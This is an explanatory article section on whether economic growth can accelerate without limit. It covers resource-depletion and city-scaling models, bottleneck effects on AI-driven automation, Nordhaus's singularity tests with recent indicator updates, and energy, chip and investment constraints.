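If Murphy's argument is right, output can grow indefinitely only if people place ever more value on what they get from a fixed amount of energy. The argument does not prove that growth must stop, because the value of a calculation has no known physical limit. The dispute concerns the distant future at present growth rates, but it would matter within decades if energy use grew by 30% a year.

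### When growth uses up an input

A growing economy can also destroy natural resources it needs. Roodman's main fit to world output becomes infinite in about 2047, and he tested the effect of resources in a separate model with five inputs: technology, capital, population, human capital (skills) and natural resources. In the first version, natural resources are fixed and have a weight of 0.1 in production. This slows growth but does not prevent output from becoming infinite.

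In the second version, the stock of resources R renews itself by 0.1% a year and the economy uses up an amount equal to 1% of output Y:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

While the economy is small, resources accumulate, so the explosion in output comes about 1,000 years earlier. Resources start to shrink once output exceeds a tenth of the stock. As output explodes, the stock collapses, and output then falls to zero.

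Output in this model gives little warning of the collapse. With a weight of 0.1, losing half of all resources lowers output by only 7%, and output doesn't halve until 99.9% of them are gone. Growth in the other inputs can easily offset these losses until just before the collapse.

Roodman does not offer this simulation as a forecast. The model holds its constants fixed, but people can respond to shortages, for example by switching to cleaner energy. He concludes that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting infinite output, so the infinities in simpler models are not a reason to dismiss the whole class of models. One example is enough to support this conclusion. The simulation is weaker evidence for his view that the world economy is unstable, because the simulated collapse follows from the assumption that depletion stays proportional to output.

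### Innovations that have to come faster

In another model, growth can continue past a singular date, but only if major innovations arrive in time. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, including the physicist Geoffrey West, developed it for cities in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). Large cities produce more per person than small ones, apparently because each resident has more contacts. Measures such as output, wages and patents rise roughly as N^1.2, where N is the city's population.

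The model divides a city's resources between maintaining its residents and adding new ones:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Here Y₀·N^β is what the city produces, R is what it takes to maintain one person, and E is what it takes to add one. Once maintenance is small relative to production, the equation reduces to the hyperbolic growth equation with feedback exponent B = β − 1, or 0.2. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, population becomes infinite at a finite date. A real city would run out of resources before then and shrink.

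An innovation avoids this by changing the constants so that the city grows more slowly at its current size. The constants have to change because the growth rate depends only on them and on population. Suppose a city grows by 2% a year and B is 0.2, so that 250 years remain before the singularity. By the time the city is ten times as large, it grows by 3.2% a year and 158 years remain. An innovation that lowers the growth rate to 2.5% increases the remaining time to 200 years, which is 42 years more than without the innovation but still less than the 250 years at the start of the previous cycle.

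Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give the time between innovations as

time between innovations ∝ 1/N^(β−1)

with N the population at the start of each cycle. According to the Santa Fe Institute, West has said that the world would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year, which he considers obviously unsustainable.

Wong and Bartlett extend the model to a whole civilisation connected by the internet. They expect it to collapse or regress when innovations can no longer keep up, unless it deliberately gives up unlimited growth. They also say that for β between 1 and 2 the intervals between innovations sum to infinity, so a civilisation that never missed an innovation could last for ever. That is true if each cycle adds the same number of people, but if each cycle doubles the population, the intervals have a finite sum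 for any β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a first interval of 100 years, infinitely many innovations would be due within about 770 years.

The value of β is the model's weakest part. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing cities of different sizes at the same time, but the model describes how one city changes as it grows. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* compares the two kinds of scaling in a developing economy and finds that they agree only under certain conditions. The idea that an online world behaves like a single city is a conjecture. World population stopped growing hyperbolically because people had fewer children, without the collapse that the model predicts when innovation comes too late.

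### The slowest input

Output may slow down long before resources run out if part of production can't keep pace with the rest. Suppose production uses two inputs that each account for half of costs. One is automated and becomes m times as plentiful, while the other stays fixed. Then

output = [½·m^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √m.

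| Growth of the automated input | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Millionfold | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

When σ is below 1, the fixed input caps output. As the automated input becomes cheaper, it accounts for a shrinking share of total spending, so improving it further adds little to output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music and teaching become relatively more expensive.

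Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production requires many tasks, and growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. At σ = ½, output can at most quadruple if AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities. It doubles because the automated tasks no longer limit production, and doubles again because workers move to the remaining half. The maximum increase is 100-fold if AI does 90% of tasks and 10,000-fold if it does 99%.

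Automation can also continue for a long time without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues suggest that two centuries of automation could have produced steady growth in this way.

The ceiling disappears if machines can do every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data, data makes machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Data or capital alone would produce only finite growth. The result requires machines that can eventually replace people within each task, so a few tasks that only people can do would restore the ceiling.

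Past data suggest that slow sectors have held back growth very little. Nordhaus found that US consumers spent a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the effect would be larger if AI made some goods much cheaper while the prices of others stayed the same.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus uses "singularity" for a sharp rise in economic growth, which he dates to when growth passes 20% a year. In his model, computing and other information capital improve at a constant rate h. If σ is above 1, this capital eventually does almost all production, and

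growth rate of output = h + s·c·e^(ht)

where s is the share of output that people save and c is a constant. The growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. When Nordhaus set h to 10% a year and σ to 1.25 and held labour constant, growth went off his chart after about 70 years.

He derived six signs that such a rise is approaching and checked them against US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them monthly and adds several others. The table compares his results with the 1 July 2026 update.

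| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous, σ is close to 1 | Dropped as hard to measure consistently |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising relative to output | No | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
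| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong evidence on three measures |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for lack of regular estimates |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to make up about 80% of all capital. But both estimates extend the trends in a straight line, which assumes that they won't accelerate. Nordhaus's tests are more reliable for showing that a singularity has not begun than for estimating how far away it is.

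The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators. Two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence overall. The strong results are less impressive than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with the range expected if its trend had stopped in 2010, so a trend that merely continued can count as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing a long rise.

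Productivity is the most direct test, and opinions about it differ. In February, Fortune (2026) reported claims of an AI-driven productivity revival and quoted the economist Stephen Brown, who pointed out that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. A productivity gain in those industries could be real but too small to show up in the whole economy, where Stanford found no break in July.

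### Power, chips and capital

AI could become much better at research and still have to wait for equipment. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that requires the exponent p in the self-improvement equation to be above 1 and, during the same period, limits on power, memory and data transfer not to hold growth back. A high p measured while computing is plentiful is therefore not enough on its own.

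Power is still a small constraint globally, but it is a serious one locally because data centres need large grid connections that take years to build. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to rise to about 945 by 2030. If their use instead doubled every year, it would take about six years to match the whole world's 2024 electricity use. In Stanford's July figures, electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its historical average, but total energy use is not.

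Chip production is also slow to expand. A factory for advanced chips costs many billions of dollars and takes several years to build. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. More demand raises prices immediately but increases supply only after these delays.

Capital may be the first input to run short. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year and invests about a quarter of it. If the five companies' spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed the world's present investment by 2032. Spending growth therefore has to slow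 within a few years unless AI raises output enough to pay for more, which would postpone the limit.

### How much room is left?

Even if output has a ceiling, it could rise very far before reaching it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that infinite output is physically impossible but argues that AI could still greatly accelerate growth. Roodman similarly writes that an economic explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

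The energy limit rules out infinite output but would affect only the very end of his fitted curve. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times 2019 output, and more than 400 times 2019 output at the start of 2046. If energy use rose in proportion, it would not equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs until two or three months before the singular date.

A limit on the speed of growth matters more. Suppose the economy followed the same curve but could never grow by more than 30% a year, because factories and power stations take time to build. It would reach that rate in about 2040, when output would be roughly 13 times the 2019 level. Output would reach 6,000 times that level in about 2063 instead of late 2046. With a maximum of 5% a year, the same increase would take 178 years.
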